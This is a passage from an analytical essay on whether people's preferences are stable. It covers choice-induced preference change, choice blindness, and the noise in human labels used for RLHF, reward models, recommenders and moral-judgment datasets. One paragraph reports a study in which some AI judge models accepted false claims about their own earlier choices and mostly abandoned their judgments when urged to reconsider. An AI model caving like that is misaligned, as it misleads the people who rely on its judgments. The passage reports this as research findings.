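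The case against using tasks to measure a general trait is strong, but stable self-reports don't rule out constructed preferences. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer propensity questions by recalling things they have done, such as skiing trips or bad investments, and these memories may change little over the years.

### Which measures could track drift

A drift model uses changes in people's answers, so its accuracy depends on how much of each change is real. When the same person answers t years apart, half the variance of the difference between the answers is the sum of real change, R × c × (1 − a^t), and noise, 1 − R. The table shows real change as a share of this total, again assuming c = 0.5 and a = 0.8 for every measure.

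| Measure | Reliability | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported smoking | 0.91 | 35% | 50% | 82% |
| Self-rated propensity | 0.61 | 8% | 14% | 41% |
| Tasks | 0.25 | 2% | 3% | 13% |

Reports of specific habits such as smoking could support a model of how an individual's behaviour changes over a year or more. They are less suitable for tracking preferences because, as Bagaïni and colleagues note, addiction and opportunity also affect behaviour. For example, someone may drive more recklessly only because she now owns a car.

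Self-rated propensity is closer to a preference, but a single question would need an interval of several years between measurements. Averaging several questions would help. The average of four equally good ratings with independent errors would have a reliability of 0.86, and real change would make up 38 per cent of the variance in one-year differences. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the respondent's mood that day affects all the ratings in an interview.

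Tasks are too unreliable to track individuals over any of these intervals. They could still track the average of a large group if the task stayed the same and practice did not change people's answers. Even then, the result would describe behaviour in that task, and another task might give a different result.

None of these measures has been shown to track drift over days or weeks, which is often the period that matters when a recommender changes what it shows. Palminteri and Chevallier propose testing people repeatedly on their phones. Tests a few days apart could separate passing moods from errors that affect only one answer, and continuing them for months would show which changes last.

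## Experiments on whether choosing changes preferences

Choosing might itself change what a person likes. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm published an experiment in which people rated several items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated all the items again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call this widening gap the spread, and the procedure the free-choice experiment. Izuma and Murayama (2013) review more than fifty years of such work in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. The items range from music albums to jobs, and the participants include amnesia patients, four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys.

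The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and actions conflict. Someone who has just turned down a poster she liked can relieve that discomfort by deciding that the poster was not so good. Another explanation is that people infer what they like from what they have done. If either is right, asking someone to choose could change her preference.

### A spread without any change

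Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the experiment would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman gives two posters 6 out of 10, but her true liking is 6.5 for one and 5.5 for the other. She chooses the better one 80 per cent of the time. When she rates them again, her ratings average 6.5 and 5.5. The chosen poster is therefore ahead by 1 point in 80 per cent of cases and behind by 1 point in the rest:

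0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

The gap has grown from zero to 0.6 points, although she likes both posters exactly as much as before. Her choice gave the researcher information that her first ratings did not.

If the true difference is d and people choose the better item with probability p, the false spread is d × (2p − 1). It disappears if people choose at random, because p is then 0.5. It also disappears if ratings contain no error, because equally rated items are then equally liked. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect as stated but holds in a particular case. The example above does not need the theorem, because it assumes that the second ratings are right on average whichever poster she chose.

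Izuma and Murayama simulated the experiment with preferences that never changed. They found a clear spread after hard choices, between items with equal ratings, and almost none after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, since turning down something one dislikes causes little discomfort. Comparing hard choices with easy ones therefore could not show whether choosing had changed preferences.

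Comparing people who chose with people who only rated the items twice did not solve the problem either. Researchers usually excluded the roughly one quarter of participants who chose the item they had rated lower, but they could not identify such people in the group that never chose. The two groups therefore differed before anyone's preferences could have changed.

The same mistake can occur when researchers measure a second choice instead of a rating. Suppose a child seems to like stickers A, B and C equally but slightly prefers some to others, and she picks A over B. Her order of preference could then be ABC, ACB or CAB, and in two of the three she likes C more than B. If all three orders are equally likely, she has only a one-in-three chance of choosing B over C. In an experiment that Chen and Risen discuss, four-year-olds chose the sticker they had rejected 37 per cent of the time. The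 researchers compared this with 50 per cent and concluded that rejecting the sticker had made it less attractive.

### Ranking twice before choosing

Chen and Risen had students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students made this choice before the second ranking. To measure the false spread, Chen and Risen had the other half make it after the second ranking. The spread is the number of places the chosen print moved up plus the number the rejected print moved down.

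| Experiment | Choice between rankings | Choice after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 80 students, who would receive one of their 12 chosen prints | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| 100 students, who would receive every print they chose | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

The spread in the last column can't be a result of the choice, because it appeared before the students knew they would have to choose. In the first experiment, the difference between the groups was well within what chance would produce. In the second, it was larger but still not quite significant (p = 0.06).

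Chen and Risen also argued that the changes between rankings were at least partly error, not real changes in taste. Their counts don't clearly support this. Of the 40 students in the first experiment who chose after both rankings, 31 put the two prints in the same order both times, and 28 of them (90 per cent) chose the print they had ranked higher. The other nine reversed the order, and eight of them (89 per cent) chose according to the newer ranking. If preferences were stable and the rankings noisy, the choices of these nine should have been harder to predict. Instead, the older ranking didn't improve on the prediction from the newer one, which in Kiley and Vaisey's analysis of survey panels would be a sign of real change. Nine students are too few to settle this, but Chen and Risen's objection holds either way, because people would also tend to choose prints they had come to like more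 for reasons unrelated to choosing.

Later studies suggest that choosing itself does have some effect. Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that controlled for the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional experiment. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants, estimated an effect of 0.40 (95 per cent interval 0.32 to 0.49), and found no evidence that publication bias explained it. An effect of this size means that a random person who has chosen shows more spread than a random person in the control group about 61 per cent of the time, if the spreads in both groups follow normal distributions.

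The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested it with lotteries for real money in a preregistered experiment. One lottery offered a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants first compared it with a plainly worse lottery, such as one with a top prize 20 pence lower, and others with a plainly better one. Almost everyone took the better lottery, so the experimenters could decide at random who would choose the original and who would reject it. Participants then compared the original with a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Over eight such comparisons, the 298 people who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, and the 288 who had rejected them did so 6.02 times.

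This is strong evidence that merely having chosen a lottery doesn't make it noticeably more attractive. It is weaker evidence about hard choices, because nobody has to give up anything desirable when one option is plainly better. The options also had exact probabilities and prizes, so they were harder to reinterpret than a poster or a holiday. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment in which people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen, though the screen showed only meaningless letters. They came to like the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not those that a computer chose for them. The statistical evidence for this was fairly weak.

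Even a real effect counts as drift only if it lasts, and a long-lasting spread is not enough to show this, because a false spread does not fade. The woman in the example would still rate her posters 6.5 and 5.5 on average a year later. Older studies without controls have conflicting results even over short periods. *When Flexibility Is Stable* cites one that found a constant spread for 30 minutes and another that found none after 90 minutes. A later experiment tested people again after three years and included a control, but Izuma and Murayama note that the control choices were made three years after the others and may have been noisier, and that the experiment did not report a significant difference from the control at the three-year test.

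### People who defend what they rejected

Researchers can also avoid the problem by deceiving people about what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected. The participant then explained why they preferred it. People noticed 11 per cent of the swaps immediately and another 9 per cent when they rated the two faces. They said at the end that something had seemed strange about a further 13 per cent. They missed the remaining two-thirds, a failure called choice blindness.

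Participants later chose from the same pairs again, without any tricks.

| Pairs | Chose the same face again |
|---|---|
| Not swapped | 93.3% |
| All swapped pairs | 56.6% |
| Swapped and noticed | 82.5% |
| Swapped and not noticed | 43.8% |

Chen and Risen's objection does not apply to the difference between the first two rows, because the experimenters decided which pairs to swap without regard to what people preferred. It does apply to the difference between the last two, because people with weak preferences may be more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently the next time, even if the swap has no effect on them.

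Participants might have repeated the false choice only to appear consistent. That is less likely to explain their final ratings, because they rated the faces one at a time and in random order. In pairs without a swap, they rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the rejected one on a 10-point scale. In swapped pairs the difference was only 0.2 points, mostly because they gave the originally rejected face a higher rating. The experiment took place in one session, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

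Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, applied the method to opinions on political issues. In two experiments, the first with 140 participants, they gave people false feedback about their own survey answers and reported lasting changes in attitude. An earlier conference paper, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, describes two sessions about a week apart. The changes persisted into the second session and were largest among people who had been free to justify the false answers at length. The procedure for asking people their opinions had therefore caused drift as defined here, at least over a week.

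The effect on voting is less certain. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to a political survey so that they appeared to support the opposing side. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and the researchers report that the procedure could shift voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. Their participants were less confident about the altered answers than about the others, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so some trace of the original opinion had apparently survived.

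### Choice blindness in AI training

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for choice blindness in the kind of task that produces data for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. For four of each person's pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants objected in 18 of these 200 cases (9 per cent).

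In the other cases, only 21 per cent of the justifications clearly fitted the response on the screen. Another 34.5 per cent fitted the one the person had originally selected, and 35.5 per cent were too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it". Some people may have noticed the swap without mentioning it, or written from memory without rereading. Others clearly accepted the substitute. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised a substitute that described Lucifer as a planet, calling it specific and accurate.

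Each swap also came after the participant had made a choice, when a developer in real training would already have recorded the correct label. Wu did not ask participants to compare the same responses again, so the experiment doesn't show whether their preferences changed or whether their original choices were stable.

Developers sometimes use AI models instead of people as judges, so Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of responses. After each comparison, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4.1 and 33 per cent. The models still had access to their first answer in the conversation. When that answer gave a choice without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. The rate for one of them, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

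Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly described the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model abandoned its choice 91.4 per cent of the time. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for newer ones. The changes are also context effects, because the conversation does not alter the underlying model.

### How wrong labels affect a reward model

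Wu next examined how much wrong labels would damage a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels on 160,800 comparisons from a public data set and trained two kinds of reward model on the result. Reversing 16.3 per cent of the labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, while halving the larger model's gap took 32.6 per cent.

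Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, changed little by comparison. It fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30 per cent were. It dropped to chance only when half the labels were reversed, because the labels then contain no information.

A calculation shows why the two measures separate. Under the usual choice model for such data, if a share p of people prefer response A to response B, the gap between their scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). When p is 0.8, the gap is 1.39. If 20 per cent of the labels are then reversed at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

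0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

and the gap shrinks to 0.75. It has nearly halved, but A still gets the higher score. With enough data, random reversals leave the order unchanged as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. The smaller gap is therefore not in itself evidence of a worse model.

Wu has other evidence of harm. One test used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses and judged the results with a model trained on the original labels. Picking improved the results less as more labels were reversed, and not at all at 50 per cent. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left most of it intact. People probably make most of their errors in close comparisons, so random reversals may understate the damage.

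But Wu introduced all these errors deliberately. The human experiment does not show that raters get 16 or 33 per cent of labels wrong, and combining its 91 per cent with those thresholds would be a mistake. To estimate how often labels are unstable, researchers have to ask the same raters the same questions again.

### Clicks that look like influence

A recommender that shows people more of what they click can create the same illusion as the free-choice experiment. Suppose a film service asks its users to rate thrillers and comedies, and an analyst studies those who rated them equally. Each of these users likes one genre a point more than the other and clicks on it first 80 per cent of the time. The service then recommends ten extra films from the clicked genre. At the next rating, that genre is ahead by an average of 0.6 points, and the analyst concludes that each extra recommendation added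 0.06 points, although the recommendations had no effect.

A preference-dynamics model fitted to this log would predict that the service could make users like any genre more by recommending it. A penalty for shifting preferences would then discourage the service from showing users the films they had liked all along.

More accurate first ratings would reduce the false spread, but slowly. Suppose that the true difference in how much users like the two genres and the error in measuring it each have a variance of 1 across users. If users always click on the genre they like more, the false spread among those with equal ratings is 0.56 points. Averaging four independent ratings of each genre cuts the error variance to 0.25 but reduces the false spread only to 0.36 points.

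The analyst could instead measure change from a rating made after the click. In the example, the clicked genre would be 0.6 points ahead in both the second and the third rating, so the apparent effect would disappear. However, this would miss any influence before the second rating, and the problem would return if the service kept adjusting its recommendations to new clicks. It would be better to randomly assign some users to receive extra thriller recommendations and others extra comedy recommendations, whatever they click on. Any later difference between the two groups, beyond chance, would be an effect of the recommendations.

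The studies of false feedback raise the opposite concern, that a service could change people's preferences while trying to measure them. If a user clicks on a thriller by accident and the service tells her that she likes thrillers, it gives her false feedback about her choice. A line on a screen may have much less effect than a card trick followed by a request for reasons, but an assistant that asks her to explain the supposed preference would come closer to the experiments. Even an accurate survey might have some effect if answering leads people to settle on a view, as the first price did in the anchoring experiments. The service could check by surveying a random half of its users and comparing what the two halves watch over the following months. A lasting difference, unlike the false spread, would be a real shift in preferences, or at least in habits, and a penalty should count it.

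## Repeated judgments from people whose answers train AI

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers who collect moral judgments for AI tools almost always survey each person only once. A single survey cannot show whether someone would answer differently the next day. Boerstler's team repeatedly gave the same people the same choices for up to two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues then ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026).

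In each comparison in *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should have priority for the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the two patients so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

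For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues measured how often each person departed from their most frequent answer. The average rate was between 6 and 20 per cent, depending on the comparison. It was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and higher when the features were evenly split.

These percentages are lower than the chance that two answers to the same question differ. If someone picks her usual patient 80 per cent of the time, two independent answers will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time. Someone who answers a question ten times by tossing a coin will usually get more of one side by luck, and will depart from that "usual" answer only 38 per cent of the time on average. A rate of 20 per cent is therefore more than half the rate that guessing would produce.

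Boerstler and colleagues found similar rates in two smaller groups of 19 and 52 people, who came to up to ten sessions. People departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time when the comparison was controversial. The larger group did so at most 1 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on which patient to choose. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. The larger group had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they changed it in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. On the controversial comparisons, they also took longer over their unusual answers (11 to 14 seconds on average) than over their usual ones (9 to 10 seconds).

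### Close decisions

Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature from her other choices, and used those weights to score both patients in a comparison. They treated a comparison as harder for her when the two scores were closer, and her answers to harder comparisons were less stable. People who used many features also gave less stable answers, as did people who took longer, though that link was weaker. They conclude that instability is not just "random noise", because it depends on how people deliberate.

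However, noise around a fixed preference should also make answers less consistent in harder cases. Keswani and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, as did the earlier calculation for reward models. Under this model, a person whose weights never change still chooses the lower-scoring patient 5 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 3, and 38 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.5. The link with difficulty does count against slips of the mouse as an explanation, since they should be about as common in easy cases as in hard ones.

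The way closeness is measured may also explain part of the link between close comparisons and unstable answers. People who answer erratically get smaller estimated weights, so all their comparisons look close. Boerstler's team avoided this by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found a correlation of 0.43 between the gap in scores and stability on the controversial comparisons.

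Shuffling the screen can also make people look less consistent than they would on a fixed screen. Suppose someone picks whichever patient is on the left when she can't decide. She is following a simple rule, but because the sides change at random, she will seem to change her mind about half the time. The shuffling turns this context effect into noise, which helps in estimating her preference because the effect averages out.

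### When two models of one person disagree

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement between two sessions, corrected for chance, tended to be slightly lower when the sessions were further apart. The correlation between agreement and time apart was −0.12, so time accounted for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in how pairs of models ranked on agreement.

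Disagreement between the models is not in itself evidence that anyone changed. With only 60 noisy choices to go on, each model is a rough copy of the person's real rule. If every model matches that rule on 90 per cent of comparisons and the errors are independent, two models agree only

0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent

of the time. Boerstler and colleagues checked how much disagreement to expect by inventing a decision-maker who never wavers. In their larger study, this decision-maker gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, settled ties by the number of elderly dependants, and so on down a fixed list. They applied the list to the comparisons that real participants had seen and fitted a model to each session. These models agreed with one another 88 to 90 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80 to 85 per cent for models of real people. The invented decision-maker also never makes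 mistakes. A person with equally fixed preferences who sometimes errs would have a lower figure, so the gap of several points doesn't establish change either.

The trend is better evidence, because sampling error does not grow with the number of days between sessions. But a trend could appear even if only the first session was unusual, perhaps because people were still getting used to the task. For someone who completed all five sessions, the first session is in one of the four pairs of neighbouring sessions, one of the three pairs two sessions apart, one of the two pairs three apart, and the only pair four apart. Agreement would therefore fall as the interval grew, even if nothing changed after the first session. An unusual final session would have the same effect. Comparing agreement between sessions one and two with agreement between sessions four and five would help to rule out these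 explanations.

The six repeated comparisons offer a more direct test, because people saw them twice in each session. Suppose a woman picks Patient A with probability p1 in one session and p2 in another, and that her answers are otherwise independent. Then

chance of disagreement between sessions = p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1),
average chance within a session = p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2),

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves (p1 − p2)². The extra disagreement between sessions is the square of the change in her leaning. If she goes from 0.9 to 0.5, her answers disagree 34 per cent of the time within sessions and 50 per cent between them, and the difference is 0.4² = 16 per cent. If she has not changed, the two rates are the same, however noisy she is.

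Keswani and colleagues do not report this comparison in the paper or its appendix, though their design provides the data for it. Even if answers changed more often between sessions than within them, the cause might not be drift. A mood that lasts through one session and is gone by the next could also produce the difference, but the difference would then be as large after two days as after eight. People might also remember an answer they gave twenty minutes earlier, which would lower the rate of change within sessions and exaggerate the difference.

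### Four groups of participants

Keswani's team then split people at the median on both the stability of their answers to the repeated comparisons and the agreement between their session models.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features at the start, fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More features at the start, fewer later |
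| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many features, with changing weights |

A split at the median puts about half the participants in the unstable category however steady they are, so the group sizes don't measure how common instability is. The evidence that weights change in the last group is also weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the shift in these people's weights, but they measure the shift as a running total of squared changes between consecutive sessions, which can't fall. Suppose that a weight never changes and that the error in each session's estimate has a variance of 1. The squared distance between consecutive sessions then averages 2, so the total averages 8 by the fifth session, although the squared distance between the first and fifth sessions still averages only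 2. Applying the lag test to the distance between the first session and each later one would be more informative.

In the two groups with stable answers, people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues see two possible reasons. People may have grown tired and fallen back on whatever mattered most to them, in which case a developer might prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought by making the choices, in which case their later answers are better. This second explanation resembles the discovered preference hypothesis, but here too it is hard to tell whether people uncovered a preference or constructed one.

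The groups also differed in how well AI models could predict their choices. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Noise alone would produce such differences, since no model can predict the random part of an answer.

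Predictions that get worse over time are more revealing. If preferences and noise stay the same, a model trained on the first session should predict answers in the fifth session as well as in the second. But in the group that was unstable on both measures, error rose with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions. The increase was small. If the logarithms in the published regression for models trained on the first session are natural, it implies that error rose from about 27 per cent at the tenth later question to 31 per cent at the 240th in this group, and from about 15 to 17 per cent in the group that was stable on both measures.

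Something about the answers therefore probably did change over the roughly eight days of the five sessions, but it may not have been the preferences. If people became less careful, their later answers would be harder to predict even if their preferences stayed the same. One could check by training a model on the last session and using it to predict the earlier ones. If preferences drifted, the model's error should be larger for sessions further back in time, but if people became careless, the early sessions should be the easiest to predict.

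The participants were lay people making hypothetical decisions, and Keswani and colleagues note that doctors might answer differently. The task also differs from the usual one in RLHF, where people judge what a model has written.

### The same greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public data sets for cases in which someone had rated the same or similar material more than once. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 people to talk with 21 language models and rate the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it, to avoid anchoring. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100.

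Ghafouri's team called a pair of ratings inconsistent if one person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of them also had identical replies. In the rest, the person may have thought one reply was better. An appendix to the paper applies the same similarity threshold to 43,933 PRISM pairs and reports that 54.9 per cent are inconsistent. Each prompt drew several replies, so many of these pairs are probably different replies to the same prompt, and people were supposed to score those replies differently.

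The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people and seven pairs of prompts, and four of the pairs differ in content. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. It is sensible to rate the second as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues judge that the other three pairs differ only in wording.

| Subject of the pair | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
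|---|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

In the reactor pair, one person gave 100 to the first wording and 0 to the second. The means also differ by 15 points, which suggests a framing effect, unless people saw a real difference between ignoring alarms and suppressing an automatic shutdown. In the app pair, more than a fifth of people gave the two wordings scores over 30 points apart, yet the means are almost equal, so the wording did not push people in one direction. Their scores may have varied at random, or the wording may have affected different people in opposite ways. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large differences in both pairs as constructed preferences. Measuring how much of the variation was noise would require showing people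 the identical prompt twice.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person typed "Hello" and scored the reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100.

They classified 25 of the 44 cases, including the greeting, as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences. For instance, one person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes in using the scale, such as when someone gave scores of both 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words. They classified the last case, about a political statement,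 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These numbers describe only inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are. They also sorted the cases partly by content, asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such an exchange. They classified all 18 cases about generic exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 about subjective, value-laden or task-based content. This pattern mostly follows from their criteria, though they take it as evidence for the classification. A person might well prefer a friendly greeting to a curt one and still use the rating slider carelessly.

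The time between ratings is also unclear, but the PRISM survey and conversations together took people 70 minutes on average, which left little time for preferences to drift. After the first turn of a conversation, Kirk and colleagues showed people two replies at once, both from the model they had rated highest. The same short reply, such as a greeting, could easily have appeared twice on one screen, and someone might have rated one copy lower because it added nothing. A greeting repeated later in a conversation may also have actually been a worse reply than it was at the start.

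### Harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent people from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. The more inconsistent half of the participants also rate prompts 13 points less harmful on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments rather than only adding noise.

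The measure behind these results uses a person's scores for all the prompts she rated on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than repeated answers to the same prompt. It divides the variance of those scores by the variance expected from a random selection of the prompts she rated. A low ratio means that she gave similar scores to the prompts on that theme.

But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose two people rate five privacy prompts of increasing severity.

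| Person | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Discriminating | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 800 |

If each person's scores for randomly selected prompts have a variance of 1,000, their ratios are 0.05 and 0.8. The second person counts as far more inconsistent, although both might repeat their own scores exactly if asked again. She is also more permissive. Some of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness may therefore come from people who distinguish between mild and serious requests, and a filter based on the ratio would remove them.

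In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly draw five people for each prompt and take the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of participants, rather than from everyone, changes the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changes it for 11. These counts need a baseline, because some verdicts are close and removing any half of the participants would probably change them. Repeatedly removing a random half would show how many changes to expect by chance.

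Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't be the whole explanation, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the prompt. This is reasonable, though people may pay less attention to greetings than to moral questions.

Another objection is that a more elaborate noise model could absorb the inconsistencies, for instance by giving each person a separate error rate. The reply is that different causes need different remedies. A developer should discard a non-attitude, but should rewrite a question whose wording sways people. A further objection is that errors average out in large data sets, and the reply is that systematic errors do not. In the reactor pair, for example, adding a thousand people who saw only the first wording would not remove the 15-point gap between the wordings.

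They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in commercial training data, or whether filtering improves the resulting models. The cost of finding out is modest. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of the questions adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They advise leaving at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat and giving each person at least 15 to 20 repeats. That many repeats is enough to identify somebody who answers at random, but not to make finer distinctions. If a person's true rate of self-agreement is 85 per cent, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

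### Averaging the answers or using the latest

Suppose a developer asks the same person the same question in five sessions and wants to estimate the person's preference at the time of the fifth. The best way to use the five answers depends on why they differ.

If a rater's preference is fixed and her five answers each have independent noise with a variance of 1, the average of the answers has an expected squared error of 1/5 = 0.2, compared with 1 for the last answer alone.

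Now suppose that there is no noise and that her preference takes a random step with a variance of 1 between sessions. The last answer is exactly right. The average is out of date, because it includes answers from before each step. The first answer misses all four steps, the second misses three, and so on. The error of the average is therefore

(1 × w2 + 2 × w3 + 3 × w4 + 4 × w5) / 5,

where w2 is the step before the second session, and so on up to w5. Its expected square is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16) / 25 = 1.2. The developer who averages does worse here than one who used the last answer in the noisy case.

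A compromise is to discount old answers, for instance by giving each answer half the weight of the one after it. The next table also includes two cases in which her preference stays the same but the noise changes. The variance of the noise falls from 5 in the first session to 1 in the last as she gains practice, or rises from 1 to 5 as she grows careless.

| Method | Constant noise | Drift without noise | Practice | Carelessness |
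|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Half weight for each older answer | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 1.66 |
| Last answer only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Discounting does fairly well in three of the four cases and badly in the last, where it gives the most weight to the worst answers. It also beats averaging in the practice column, even though preferences haven't drifted there. So a developer can't conclude that people's preferences have changed just because discounting improves predictions.

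The same choice arises on a larger scale when training AI on people's judgments. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) propose a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version gives less weight to older comparisons. They argue that standard methods treat changed preferences as noise in the labels and so learn the old preferences, which make up most of the data. In their experiments, the new method did better under strong drift and matched the standard one when there was little or none. With many thousands of comparisons, little noise remains even after discounting, so the loss is hard to notice. The loss is substantial with only five answers from one person, as in the table, where discounting raises the error under constant noise from 0.20 to 0.35.

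Other methods treat inconsistent answers as errors. Keswani and colleagues cite Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) on training that is robust to noisy feedback, in which some of the labels are wrong. Suppose someone chooses Patient A in three sessions and then Patient B in two. A method designed for random errors will favour A and treat the last two answers as probable mistakes. With the halved weights, B gets 24/31 of the total and wins. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting for legitimate changes of mind and robust training for random variation, but they stress that a developer has to know which one is present.

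Real answers probably contain both. If the noise has a variance of s and the steps a variance of q, the expected squared errors are

average: 0.2s + 1.2q,
half weights: 0.35s + 0.30q,
last answer: s.

Of the three methods, averaging is best when q is less than about 0.17 times s, the last answer is best when q is more than about 2.2 times s, and half weights are best in between. To estimate s and q for ratings, a developer could repeat some questions within each session and some across sessions, and apply the lag test. The differences within each session would also show whether noise was rising or falling. The error formulas assume that changes last, but Kiley and Vaisey found that opinions on most survey questions only fluctuate around a baseline. If that is true of the ratings and the developer wants to know the baseline, the average is the better choice even if each fluctuation was real.

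In the kidney study, repeated questions can't distinguish a tired person who looks only at waiting time from someone who has decided after long thought that waiting time matters most, because both give consistent answers. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. This could help, although experiments on choice blindness suggest that people will give reasons even for choices they never made. The developer could also randomly assign some people to much shorter sessions. If they kept using more of the features than everyone else, fatigue would be the likelier explanation for the others' narrower focus, and the developer would have reason to give the earlier answers more weight.

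## A recommender model that learns preference shifts

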